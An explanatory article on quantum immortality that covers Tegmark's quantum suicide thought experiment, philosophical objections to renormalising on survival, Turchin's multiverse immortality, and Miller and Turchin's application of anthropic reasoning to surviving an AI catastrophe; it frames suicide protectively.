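# Quantum immortality in arguments about AI extinction risk and worst-case suffering

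## The quantum suicide thought experiment and the claim of immortality

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should always expect to experience her own survival. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality, so whatever danger a person faces, a version of her survives on some branch. The claim became widely known through the quantum suicide thought experiment, in which an observer's life depends on repeated quantum measurements. Alexey Turchin, who writes on life extension and global catastrophes, the economist James Miller and others on the web forum LessWrong have since applied it to artificial intelligence. They ask how anyone might survive an AI catastrophe, what surviving would show about the size of the danger, and whether the surviving branches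 would be terrible ones. Their discussion often refers to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and s-risks, which are risks of suffering vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far.

None of this gives anyone a reason for self-harm, and writers who take the claim seriously say so. Before making his argument in *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) calls the idea one of the strongest arguments against suicide, since he thinks an attempt would leave a person alive, injured and still suffering. He urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help. The physicist Lev Vaidman, who rejects the claim, would refuse to take part in such an experiment because the worlds in which he is dead would far outweigh the one in which he lives. He gives this reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation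 of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026).

### One measurement, two branches

Spin is a property of atoms and smaller particles. When a physicist measures the spin of a silver atom along a chosen axis, the answer is always either "up" or "down". Before the measurement the atom need not be in either condition. It can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two:

α|up⟩ + β|down⟩

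The numbers α and β are amplitudes. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome equals the squared size of its amplitude. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the chance of "up" is 0.36 and the chance of "down" is 0.64. *Against Many Worlds*, by the philosophers of physics Adlam and Barandes (2026), notes that experiments have confirmed the rule's consequences, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

Physicists disagree about what becomes of the superposition when somebody looks. In a collapse theory the measurement makes the state jump to one of its two terms, at the odds that the Born rule gives. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that no jump ever happens. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change over time, then applies to the measuring device and to the person reading it as well, and the superposition spreads to them:

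α|up⟩|she sees up⟩ + β|down⟩|she sees down⟩

Both terms remain, and each contains a definite result and an observer who remembers seeing only that result. A process called decoherence soon makes interference between the two terms negligible, and from then on each is effectively a separate history, or branch. *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Tegmark, 1997) explains that Everett postulated no special moment of splitting. There is a single quantum state throughout, and talk of branches is an approximation that becomes good once interference is negligible.

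The measure of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude. In a single world that number would be a probability. In many worlds both outcomes happen, so the number's meaning is less obvious. People on a branch of small measure would notice nothing unusual; Vaidman writes that he would see the same brightness however tiny his own measure was. He therefore adds the postulate that an observer should set her subjective probability for an outcome in proportion to the total measure of the worlds where it occurs. Adlam and Barandes reply that nothing in many worlds can justify that step. They argue that the fraction of red marbles in a jar, say 43 out of 100, becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble, whereas in many worlds nobody draws a branch. If they are right, many worlds cannot account for the statistics that are the main evidence for quantum theory, and quantum immortality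 loses its physical basis. Vaidman accepts that he has added a postulate but regards it as a natural one that leaves the underlying mathematics unchanged.

Many worlds has long been a minority view with a steady following. In an informal poll at the 1997 workshop where Tegmark spoke, it received 8 of 48 votes. In a *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 researchers, reported in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* in July 2025, 15% favoured it, while 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation that textbooks usually teach. Only about a quarter of the respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct.

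### Tegmark's experiment

The main interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions for every experiment physicists have carried out. Tegmark could think of only one feasible test that would distinguish many worlds from collapse, and others had described it before him. Turchin credits the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), Bruno Marchal (1991) and the physicist Euan Squires (1994). O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, adds that the first edition of Squires's book dates from 1986. Everett probably had the idea even earlier but never published it.

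In Tegmark's version a device measures the spin of an atom whose two amplitudes are equal, 1/√2 each. On "up" the device clicks. On "down" the observer dies, too quickly to perceive the result. For a first run of ten trials she stands aside while an assistant operates the device, and here every interpretation predicts the same thing, a random-looking mixture of ups and downs. Then her own life comes to depend on the outcome. After one such trial the state is

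(1/√2)|up⟩|she hears a click⟩ + (1/√2)|down⟩|she is dead⟩

Under a collapse theory, only one of these terms remains, with even odds for each, so over a series of trials she should expect perhaps a click or two and then nothing. Under the many-worlds interpretation, both terms are real. Tegmark reasons that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the trial, and that the change happens too fast for her to notice. He concludes that she is certain to hear the click.

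The usual calculation would give her a probability of one half. Tegmark doesn't use it here because he says probabilities have no meaning for a dead observer. In effect, he drops the branch where she is dead and rescales the rest so that the weights again sum to one (½ ÷ ½ = 1). The inference from "she survives in one branch" to "she is certain to survive" depends on this renormalisation, which does not come from the Schrödinger equation.

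After ten trials, the branch with ten clicks has a measure of 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Renormalising raises this to 1. On a collapse theory, 1 in 1,024 is her chance of still being alive, so after hearing ten clicks she concludes that she has ruled out collapse at a confidence level of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. More trials would bring this figure as close to 100% as she likes. But 99.9% is only the chance that she would have died if collapse were true. Her survival supports many worlds only if many worlds made the ten clicks certain for her, and philosophers dispute whether survival is evidence for many worlds at all.

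The assistant, by contrast, sees her die in 1,023 of the 1,024 equally weighted sequences of results that ten trials can produce. Even in the remaining one, he has seen only a long run of luck, which a collapse theory also allows. Tegmark found it ironic that the experiment's result could never persuade anyone but her.

### What the argument needs

Three claims tend to travel together under the name of quantum immortality, and they need very different support.

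Under many worlds, there is a branch in which the experimenter survives as long as survival has an amplitude above zero, which it clearly does in Tegmark's set-up.

The physics is the same whether or not the observer should expect to find herself on that branch. Squires argued that nobody can observe her own instant death, so survival is the only thing she can observe and its subjective probability must be 1. Someone could accept his premise and still think there is an even chance that the observer will observe nothing further. Defenders of many worlds disagree about this inference. O'Brien calls those who accept it immortalists, giving Tegmark as his example, and those who reject it mortalists, including the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace.

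The most ambitious claim is that the same holds for ordinary deaths from illness, accident or age. Turchin sees no reason why it should not. He grants that dying in bed is more complicated than a spin measurement, but says there will still be timelines in which a person died and timelines in which she lived. The philosopher David Lewis reasoned in the same way in a 2001 lecture, and feared that the result would be endless decline. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (Bruce, 2004) gives the example of a road accident in which one extra photon striking the retina might have been enough to make the pedestrian look up in time, and on some branch it did.

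Tegmark himself did not go this far. Bruce reprints a cautionary note from Tegmark's website that gives three conditions for the argument to work. The trigger must be quantum, so that a superposition of living and dead really forms. Death, or at least unconsciousness, must come faster than the observer can become aware of the outcome, because otherwise there is a version of her who knows what is about to happen. And death must be virtually certain, with no real chance of mere injury. Tegmark writes that most accidents and common causes of death clearly fail to meet all three.

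Bruce doubts that requiring a quantum trigger excludes much, because chaotic processes magnify tiny quantum differences so quickly that the tumbling balls of a lottery machine will land differently on different branches. He agrees entirely with the condition about injury, and his arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose the harmless outcome has a 1 in 100 million chance, and the mechanism fails one time in a hundred and leaves the person hurt. Then, even after excluding every branch where the person dies, the injured survivors outweigh the unharmed ones by a million to one. Bruce doubts that anyone has ever built a comparable machine reliable enough to reverse those odds. So renormalising on survival, even if legitimate, favours whichever way of surviving has the most measure, rather than the outcome the observer had in mind.

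Tegmark's deeper doubt concerns gradual death. As Bruce reports it, Tegmark agrees that he cannot experience a branch from which he is absent, but he can experience one in which his thinking slows and his memory fades, so he is confident that he can fade away gradually. Wallace similarly points out that part of a brain can retain some consciousness after the rest has stopped working. This damages the extension because renormalising needs a sharp line between branches that contain the observer and branches that do not. At each moment of an ordinary death, there are far more branches on which she is slightly less conscious than branches on which she makes a freakish recovery. If she excludes only the branches on which she is absent, she should still expect her consciousness to fade.

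A few imaginable events would be sudden enough. O'Brien's example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would spread at the speed of light. It would destroy everyone in its path before they could see it coming.

### Multiverse immortality

In 2018, Turchin detached the idea from quantum mechanics. He starts from observer-moments, the shortest periods of subjective experience, each lasting tens of milliseconds. He writes O(I, t) for the moment that observer I has at time t, and defines immortality as the condition that for every O(I, t) there exists at least one O(I, t+1), so that no observer-moment is the last. The definition does not mention measure, so a successor on a branch of any weight satisfies it. Turchin acknowledges that the definition tacitly assumes the mere existence of a successor is enough, and that most objections target this assumption.

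Many worlds is one way to provide the successors. Turchin's umbrella term, multiverse immortality, also covers a universe large enough to contain copies of a person in distant regions, and a universe that lasts long enough for her whole life to recur with a different ending. All of these have to meet two conditions.

One requirement is that for every situation in which an observer dies, the world contains a copy of her, with the same history up to that point, who survives. This requires a very large and varied universe, and minds of finite size, since only something finite can be expected to repeat. Turchin estimates the visual content of a single moment of experience at around a megabyte. Variety is necessary because repetition alone would repeat the death too. In Turchin's example, a pilot's spacecraft is falling into the Sun, and there must be some history in which a passing vessel picks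 her up or, more probably, in which she is dreaming.

The other condition, which concerns personal identity, is that the copy's survival has to count as the person's own. Turchin compares this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys her and builds an exact duplicate on Mars. He argues that anyone willing to regard the duplicate as herself should say the same of a copy that already exists far away. One difference, he notes, is that the number of surviving copies keeps falling in multiverse immortality.

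Two views of identity differ on which future people count as you. On the path-based view, a future person is you only if she is causally continuous with you, as tomorrow's self is with today's. Branching does not break that continuity, because two successors can both develop continuously from one person. On the state-based view, any sufficiently similar mind is you, wherever it is and however it came about. In *Quantum Immortality*, an essay on the AI version of the argument, Miller and Turchin associate immortality through many worlds with the path-based view and immortality through a very large universe with the state-based one.

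They also show that the choice changes the probabilities. If ten copies of a person are made at once, her chance of being any given one is 1 in 10. If each copy is made from the one before, following the path halves her chance at every step, so the tenth copy gets only 1 in 1,024. A state-based count includes every copy in the finished pool, regardless of the order in which they were made.

A table in Turchin's preprint of *Forever and Again* shows which combinations of theories of the universe and theories of identity would imply immortality. Its last row is open individualism, the view that all sentient beings are the same subject.

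| View of identity | Many worlds | Very large universe (cosmic inflation) | Only the visible universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path-based | Yes | No | No |
| Open individualism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The quantum version assumes less about identity, since it works on either of the main views, but more about physics. Turchin thinks cosmology supports a very large universe better than anything yet supports many worlds, which he regards as currently untestable. Six of the nine cells are marked "Yes", and he suggests a credence of about 0.5 that some form of multiverse immortality is true. Such numbers are arbitrary, as he admits. Nothing makes the nine cells equally likely, and three of the six "Yes" cells come from open individualism, according to which a person survives for as long as anybody does.

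The table also leaves out a view of identity that Turchin mentions elsewhere in the paper. He concedes that if a person's existence is tied to her measure, lowering that measure may amount to death. On that view, the "Yes" under many worlds is uncertain, because only about a thousandth of her measure remains after ten of Tegmark's trials.

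## Whether a surviving branch is a reason to expect survival

### Premature renormalisation

In 2000 the philosopher Peter J. Lewis presented the inference as a choice between joining Schrödinger's cat in its box for an hour, with a 50% chance of dying, and refusing, with a significant risk of a punishment that is bad but not life-threatening. He argued that under the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many worlds, you should get in the box. Only one branch will contain a successor of yours, and that successor will be unharmed, so you should assign probabilities only to outcomes you survive. Lewis thought this conclusion was absurd and attributed the problem to the many-minds interpretation.

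Suppose you rate getting out of the box unharmed at 100, dying at 0 and refusing to get in at 90. Each branch has a measure of 0.5, so getting in is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and you refuse. If you keep the physics the same but drop the fatal branch and rescale the surviving branch's measure to 1, getting in is worth (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 100 = 100, and you accept.

David Papineau's *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003) argues that the mistake is rescaling the probabilities prematurely. The woman who walks out of the box is right to be 100% sure that she survived. But you have to choose before the hour begins, when survival has only a 50% chance relative to the branch you are on, and Papineau sees no reason to base that choice on the certainty she has afterward.

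O'Brien objects that this takes objective chances for granted, and many worlds has none, because every outcome happens. Branches have measures, but the two sides dispute how a person who is about to branch should turn those measures into expectations. The objection is fair against Papineau, but it doesn't help Tegmark, because if the measures alone do not justify an expectation of 50%, they do not justify one of 100% either.

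One motive for leaving out the fatal branch is the belief that only experiences have value, so a branch where you have none doesn't matter. Papineau replies that a person can sensibly care whether her secret garden flourishes after her death. Besides, if a future with your experiences is worth something, a future without them is worth less, and decisions depend only on such comparisons. Wallace objects, in O'Brien's summary, that if our inability to experience oblivion meant we shouldn't expect it, nobody should expect to die even in a world that never branches.

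O'Brien thinks Wallace's parody overlooks the survivor who, under many worlds but not in a single world, carries on the dead person's life. Carroll thinks this is not enough, for two reasons. First, many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, and the branch where it happens is as real as the one where they survive. Second, once the branches separate, the people on them are different people. A survivor does nothing for the version who dies, just as a version of you winning a million on another branch is little comfort if you lose a dollar on this one.

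In O'Brien's view, "What should I expect?" can mean two things. The first is "What will happen?", which the Born rule answers, counting the fatal branch. The second is "In which future should I expect to find myself?", which he treats as a conditional question: given that I have successors, what will they experience? Similarly, a woman who wonders what home she could give a child can ignore the futures in which she stays childless. The comparison works, but knowing that any survivor will have survived does not tell anyone whether to take the risk, just as knowing what home she could offer does not tell the woman whether to have the child.

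### A lottery that only winners survive

Turchin illustrates the disagreement with a bet. Bob has a 0.1 chance of winning $1,000 and dies if he loses. If all branches count, Bob's expected winnings are 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, the same as in an ordinary lottery. If only the branches where he survives count, his expected winnings are $1,000, because every surviving Bob has won. Turchin warns that anyone who tried this would most likely end up dead or seriously injured, and without the money.

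Both figures leave out the value of Bob's life. Let L be the value in dollars that he places on being alive afterwards, and compare the fatal lottery with a harmless one at the same odds:

| Rule | Harmless lottery | Fatal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| All branches count | L + $100 | 0.1L + $100 |
| Only survivors' branches count | L + $100 | L + $1,000 |

Under the first rule, the threat of death makes Bob worse off by nine-tenths of the value of his life. Under the second, it makes him $900 better off, although winners receive no more money than before. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) uses the same comparison to argue against the survivors-only rule. He writes that whether you prefer the fatal version should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead if you lost the money.

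Turchin says the answer depends on what a person values. Some values concern the world, as in his example of a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's cure. If she plays the fatal lottery, the child has neither the cure nor a mother in nine-tenths of the worlds, so she refuses. Turchin thinks most of our evolved values are like hers, since evolution favours those who leave descendants in the largest share of worlds. But someone who cares only about his own experience could ignore the worlds where he feels nothing.

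Bob must be selfish to accept the lottery, but he must also be indifferent to how much future experience he has, as long as what remains is good. Kaufman compares this to average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average welfare rather than its total.

Turchin links values about the world to causal decision theory and values about experience to evidential decision theory. The link is weak, because the theories differ on whether to judge an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence for, and neither requires an agent to ignore the outcomes in which she is dead. His stronger argument is that if everyone reasoned like Bob, the world would soon be empty and the money would be worthless.

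### Loss of measure and merging minds

Jacques Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, traces the mistake to a confusion between two quantities. He uses "measure" for the amount of consciousness on a branch, which he takes to be proportional to the squared amplitude. Effective probability is a ratio of measures:

effective probability of an outcome = (measure that sees the outcome) ÷ (total measure)

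An ordinary spin measurement leaves the total measure unchanged, so a branch's measure and its effective probability, which is its share of the total, change together and needn't be distinguished. A fatal trial halves the total. Afterwards, the effective probability of having survived is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, but the measure of the surviving branch is still 0.5. Renormalising is therefore correct for a question asked after the trial, but anyone who renormalises when deciding beforehand will overlook the loss. Mallah concludes that the trial is, for all practical purposes, equivalent to a 50% chance of death.

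He also doubts that the speed of death can matter as much as Tegmark's set-up requires. If death took several minutes, everybody would agree that the trial had been a bad idea, and the survivors would have gained nothing by the end, since no consciousness jumps across to them. The survivors of an instantaneous version are physically identical to them, so they have gained nothing either.

Turchin replies that measure can also rise. If two women, Alice 1 and Alice 2, differ only in whether they remember their first cup as green or yellow, and both forget the colour, they have the same mind. On the state-based view of identity, each then has twice her former measure. Every further bit of information they forget doubles it again. Forgetting a thousand bits would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, enough to make up for a thousand trials with even odds of survival. Minds usually become simpler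 as death approaches, so such merging might offset the measure that a dying person loses.

The reply implies that a person could gain a larger share of the universe by losing her memories, which Turchin calls absurd. He argues that critics who exclude quantum immortality by multiplying by measure must accept this absurdity too. Mallah need not accept it, because merging changes how much of the total consciousness counts as Alice 1 without adding to the total. There are two units of consciousness both before and after the Alices forget, and if one of the two then dies, the total still falls by half. Turchin also says the reply seems to work only for copies with no causal connection, as in a very large universe. He is unsure whether branches of the quantum state can merge in this way, so the reply gives the least help to quantum immortality proper.

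### Whether survival confirms many worlds

A person could reject everything so far and still agree with Tegmark that surviving is evidence for many worlds. Whether she is right depends on how she describes her evidence. Suppose she gives many worlds a credence of 15% and then survives ten trials, which had a 1 in 1,024 chance under collapse. If her evidence is that a survivor exists on some branch, this was certain under many worlds, and her credence should rise to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85/1,024), or about 99.4%. But her credence should stay at 15% if her evidence is that she in particular survived, and this was no more likely under many worlds than under collapse, as may be the case.

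According to O'Brien, Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, treats survival like an ordinary measurement result, which does not confirm many worlds. When a physicist measures spin up, many worlds guarantees that some version of her would get that result, but nobody counts it as confirmation because nothing guaranteed that she would be that version.

Mallah reaches the same conclusion by counting people. If 200 people in a population of 10 billion undergo one trial, about 100 survive, whether there is one world or many. The effective probability that a given observer is one of these survivors is 100 in 10 billion on either theory, so finding that you are one of them favours neither theory.

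Turchin answers that this works only for short runs. In a single world, 200 participants fall to fewer than one on average after eight rounds. After 20 rounds, the chance that anyone is left is about 200 ÷ 2²⁰, or 1 in 5,200. (He gives 1 in 4,096 because he rounds 200 up to 256.) If anyone does survive, he takes this as evidence that reality is much larger than a single classical world. A person who lived to about 140 would be similar evidence without any experiment, since the longest life on record is 122 years.

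Mallah had already conceded part of this. If you were the only observer who ever existed, and you survived many trials and lived long afterwards, you would have evidence for many worlds, because in a single world probably nobody would have been left to observe anything. But this does not apply to Turchin's case, which includes 10 billion other people, because the average number of 20-round survivors among them is equally tiny on both theories. Long runs of survival then support many worlds only if you may reason from "there is a survivor somewhere" and ignore the more specific fact about who survived and on which branch.

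Mallah also argues that our present ages are evidence against immortality. If a person's experiences went on forever, nearly all of them would come after a normal lifespan, so her probability of finding herself at an ordinary age would be effectively zero. Turchin replies that someone who knows her age is not a random draw from her own lifetime, just as someone who knows it is Tuesday is not a random draw from Mondays and Tuesdays. An immortal also has to pass through the age of 40. Mallah's argument therefore depends on the assumption that we should reason as if we were random samples, which philosophers dispute in many other settings.

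### O'Brien's defence

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which *Synthese* accepted for publication, examines what one must accept or give up in order to reject quantum immortality. O'Brien grants that one can reject it and does not try to prove it. He addresses defenders of the many-worlds interpretation who posit the quantum state and very little else, and who are reductionists about personal identity, meaning they think there are no facts about who is who beyond the physical and psychological ones.

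A reductionist about personal identity has trouble accepting Papineau's distinction between "there is a survivor" and "I am the survivor". After an ordinary spin measurement, two observers remain, and each can learn which of them she is. After a fatal trial, "I" could refer to only one person, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology and adds no evidence. To make it informative, Papineau seems to need David Lewis's account of identity, on which two people with exactly similar pasts existed all along and one was always going to die. The survivor then discovers which of them she was. But reductionists deny that any fact distinguishes two exactly similar people.

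The other drawback of accepting Papineau's argument concerns fine-tuning. Slightly different physical constants would apparently have made life impossible, and many physicists and philosophers explain our luck by supposing that many universes exist with different constants. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that other universes don't explain why *this* one permits life. O'Brien points out that Papineau's argument has the same form, so anyone who accepts it should also give up the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all indicated that they find this kind of explanation viable.

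Mallah's account suggests that the fine-tuning argument and the case of the surviving experimenter can be treated differently. He accepts the fine-tuning argument because a single universe would probably have contained no observers, whereas a world in which one experimenter dies still has billions of them. This distinction relies on counting observers and doesn't require a hidden essence that makes a person who she is. Its drawback is that it treats us as random samples of all observers, but reductionists can accept that.

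O'Brien reaches a more modest conclusion about decisions made before a trial. Wallace has derived the Born rule from axioms about rational choice, but the derivation starts from a given set of rewards, and the two sides disagree about whether oblivion belongs in that set. Wallace does not claim that his argument is conclusive. O'Brien argues that a mortalist who wants a conclusive argument must add an axiom about which values are rational, which fits poorly with a worldview whose supporters pride themselves on its simplicity. Without that axiom, there is no fact about which side is right. The immortalist then cannot be refuted, but her claim is weaker than Tegmark's. Tegmark predicted that the observer would certainly hear the click, whereas O'Brien defends only the immortalist's right to look at things that way.

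O'Brien tells a story to break the tie. Some decades from now, a new kind of fusion reactor supplies nearly all of humanity's energy. After the reactors have run for more than twenty years, physicists with an apparently complete theory find that they should be triggering vacuum decay so often that everyone ought to expect destruction within five minutes. The physicists find no error and eventually conclude that many worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying nearly every branch all along. People are terrified at first, but terror is hard to sustain in a pleasant and stable world, and shutting the reactors down at once would bring famine and war. A new generation grows up expecting to survive. O'Brien infers that immortalism is the attitude people could actually live with and counts this in its favour.

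The weakness is that O'Brien consults only the survivors. Nobody on the destroyed branches can report that expecting to survive served her badly, so the story renormalises on survival a second time, now by counting only survivors' opinions instead of only their outcomes. People also get used to real dangers in a single world, and their calm does not make them safe. O'Brien anticipates the charge of bias and replies that, where no objective answer exists, such habits reveal what people value, but they may equally reveal what people stop thinking about.

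The physicists in the story might instead conclude that the theory is wrong. If the average wait is five minutes, the measure left after twenty years is around 10 to the power of −900,000. Anyone who counts lost measure in the usual way, and allows even a tiny chance that the theory is wrong, should draw this conclusion.

O'Brien limits his defence to cases in which the branching and the death coincide. If there is any delay, the observer is already on one branch without knowing which, and she has no reason to be certain that it is the safe one. He calls this a powerful objection, but answers that it may be indeterminate when branching happens. If vacuum decay began far away, for example, we could say either that we have been on a doomed branch for years or that the branching reaches us only when the destruction does. Ordinary deaths rarely come that suddenly, so this answer does not extend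 his defence to them.

### Whether many worlds can supply the probabilities

All these arguments assume that measures can guide expectations in some way. In July 2026, Adlam and Barandes argued that measures cannot do this under the many-worlds interpretation, because all three ways to obtain the Born rule fail.

One way to justify the Born rule under many worlds is to add it as an axiom. But branches emerge from the quantum state through decoherence and are not among the theory's basic ingredients, so a physicist can't simply stipulate their probabilities, just as she couldn't derive tables from chemistry and then stipulate that they are yellow. A second way is to deduce the rule from principles of rational choice, as Wallace does. Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should follow those principles. The natural answer is that following them makes success more probable, but this presupposes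 the probabilities that the deduction was supposed to establish. A third way is to extrapolate from past experiments. Under many worlds, however, every possible future follows any past record on some branch, so past agreement with the rule gives no reason to expect that agreement to continue.

If they are right, Papineau's 50% is as unfounded as Tegmark's 100%. They suspect that the same problem affects every argument that assigns probabilities to where in reality one is located, including anthropic arguments. That would also undercut Mallah's counting of observers and the fine-tuning argument O'Brien appeals to.

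Physicists in general have not settled the matter. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025), the original *Nature* report of a survey of physicists, lists as a drawback of many worlds that it may not account for our ability to predict that some outcomes are more likely than others. In the survey, 15% favoured many worlds, 17% favoured approaches that treat quantum states as information only, and 7% favoured Bohmian mechanics, in which particles follow definite paths. These shares measure popularity, not the probability that an interpretation is true. Many worlds requires the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, to be real, but respondents were divided on this: 36% thought it represents something real, and 47% considered it simply a useful tool. Three-quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually.

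## From personal survival to surviving an AI catastrophe

### A digit of π and seven coins

In November 2024, Miller and Turchin assumed quantum immortality is true and asked what a believer should expect to save her. In their puzzle, a woman guesses the tenth digit of π and goes to sleep. A machine then tosses seven coins whose results depend on quantum chance. She wakes up if her guess is right or if all seven coins land heads. Otherwise she dies in her sleep.

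The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and seven heads have a 1 in 128 chance. Suppose she wakes up. A right guess would have saved her for certain, while after a wrong one she would have needed the coins, so the probability that she guessed right is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 0.934

This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and doesn't depend on quantum immortality. If 1,280 people went through the same night in a single world, about 128 would guess right, and about 9 of the other 1,152 would survive because of the coins. Of the 137 survivors, 128 (93.4%) would have guessed right.

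Threatening a woman's life cannot reveal the tenth digit of π to her, because the digit is the same on every branch. Yet if she is certain the evening before that she will wake up, she could wrongly reason that people who wake up have usually guessed the digit correctly, so her own guess is probably right.

A path-based calculation avoids this. If her guess is right, she survives. If it is wrong, there is still a branch with seven heads, and under quantum immortality she is certain to find herself there. Since she survives either way, her survival is no evidence about the digit. The probability that she guessed right stays at 10%, so she should expect to survive because of the coins.

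The two answers differ in when she renormalises. She gets 93.4% by pooling all the surviving branches, weighted by measure, and renormalising once. She gets 10% by first renormalising the wrong-guess case on its own, which turns its 1/128 into 1, and then combining it with the other case.

| View | Guess is right, the evening before | Guess is right, after waking |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects quantum immortality | 10% | 93.4% |
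| Accepts it and pools all survivors | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Accepts it and follows each path | 10% | 10% |

Only the person who rejects quantum immortality changes her mind overnight. She does so reasonably, because she had only a 10.7% chance of waking up, and waking up is evidence that she guessed the digit correctly. The path-based believer avoids the absurdity about π, but as a result she still thinks in the morning that the coins probably saved her, even though 93.4% of the survivors in the single-world experiment would look up the digit and find that they had guessed right.

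One commenter on the essay thinks no special theory is necessary. He compares believing in quantum immortality to hearing from a genie that you will become immortal, and says you should update on it in the usual way. That works if the genie might have said no. But quantum immortality implies that you survive whatever the digit is, so it gives you no information about the digit.

### Easy alignment or good luck

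In Miller and Turchin's essay, an "AI doomer" is someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. She might be wrong about the danger and survive because alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend, is easy, or because AI never becomes powerful enough to be a threat. Or she might be right and survive because humanity gets extremely lucky. Miller and Turchin treat the difficulty of alignment like the digit of π, as a fact that is the same on every branch, and luck like the coins. They also reuse the probabilities, 10% for the digit and 1 in 128 for the coins.

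If humanity is still here long after the danger has passed, anyone who started with those numbers can conclude that the doomers were probably wrong. But that result depends on the figure for luck, which Miller and Turchin simply assume. If luck would save humanity one time in five, the probability that the doomers were wrong falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. Neither calculation gives a doomer reason to change their mind today, because humanity hasn't yet survived the danger.

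Turchin points out that alignment also differs from the digit. In a very large universe, people much like the woman take the same test with other digits and some of them guess right, but the difficulty of alignment would be the same for every civilisation. If you infer from your future survival that alignment is easy, you are therefore drawing a conclusion about the whole universe. He compares this to a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates one person on heads or a thousand on tails. Someone who counts her own existence as evidence puts the probability of tails at 1,000/1,001, while someone who doesn't stays at one half. Turchin says that inferring easy alignment resembles the first position, and he considers it a much stronger claim than a premonition about the coins.

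Miller and Turchin see three ways to respond to the puzzle. The first is to ignore quantum immortality or give up on estimating the probabilities. The second is to accept 93.4% the evening before, and with it the ability to discover digits of π by risking your life. The third is to suppose that chance events already lean towards your survival, an idea they call the future anthropic shadow. They take the third seriously mainly because they find the others so unsatisfactory. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that a doomer who believes in quantum immortality must reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond it, a problem that doomers who don't believe in it avoid.

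The reason people expect to survive could affect how they invest. If the doomers are right about the power of AI and luck saves humanity anyway, Miller and Turchin expect a company such as Microsoft to give the best long-term returns. If the doomers are wrong because AI stays limited, such a company would do less well. An investor therefore has to estimate why she will survive in order to choose a portfolio.

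Someone who rejects quantum immortality can still choose one. Her money is useless to her if she is dead, so she can leave the fatal outcomes out of this decision and weigh the rest at 0.1 to 0.007, which gives the same 93.4%. She still believes that the danger is probably real, and she should use that belief when she decides whether to help prevent a catastrophe, because the work matters most in the worlds that would otherwise end.

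Reputation works in a similar way, since future generations can judge the doomers only if humanity survives. People will remember the doomers as wise if luck saves humanity, and as fools if the danger was never real. Miller and Turchin suggest that showing the flaws in the simple Bayesian estimate might persuade status-conscious people to side with the doomers, although it would give them no new evidence about AI.

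### A war that slows AI

Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could destroy the factories and hold back AI everywhere. Miller and Turchin quote an argument from a social media post that people are more likely to find themselves in histories where computing power is scarce, because cheap computing would have let AI kill them. Its examples are cryptocurrency miners buying up graphics chips, a pandemic disrupting supply chains, and a war over Taiwan. If quantum immortality works this way, a growing risk of war could be an early sign that you are on a branch where you survive.

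Suppose war breaks out on branches with 10% of the total measure. Humanity then survives AI on half of those branches by measure, but on only 1% of the peaceful ones. Among the survivors, the share who remember a war is

0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

We can accept that figure as a description of the survivors, and Turchin conjectures that people alive now should also expect war with a probability closer to 85% than 10%. But the peaceful branches haven't lost any measure yet, so the chance of war today is still 10% under the Born rule. Turchin concedes that he hasn't proved the conjecture, because it isn't clear how measure could "move back in time". He suggests that we might think of ourselves as drawn from whole timelines instead of single moments, so that timelines with many future observers count for more.

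The blogger akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies the idea to world politics. He guesses that a conventional war between the United States and China would delay human-level AI by about five years and a nuclear one by several decades. Turchin replies in a comment that five years would not be enough, because the people living after the war must greatly outnumber those who lived before it. He says this would take about a thousand years at roughly our present level of technology, and imagines a world where drones constantly attack large computing centres and chip factories. Another commenter dismisses the idea as magic under a new name, and writes that nobody would take seriously a claim that a God-given power of the soul protects civilisation from extinction.

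In 2024, Miller and Turchin noted that Nvidia seemed likely to produce 3 million of its H100 AI chips that year, which did not suggest a shortage. They pointed instead to the continuing risk of war and to recent earthquakes around Taiwan. By December 2026, no shortage had stopped AI development. Companies were building data centres on an enormous scale, and models were improving faster than two years earlier.

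Believers can reply that the war may still come, or that people may survive some other way. Turchin also allows for a "logical" shadow, in which AI gives diminishing returns or some alignment method works better than expected. The conjecture fits so many outcomes that almost nothing could count against it.

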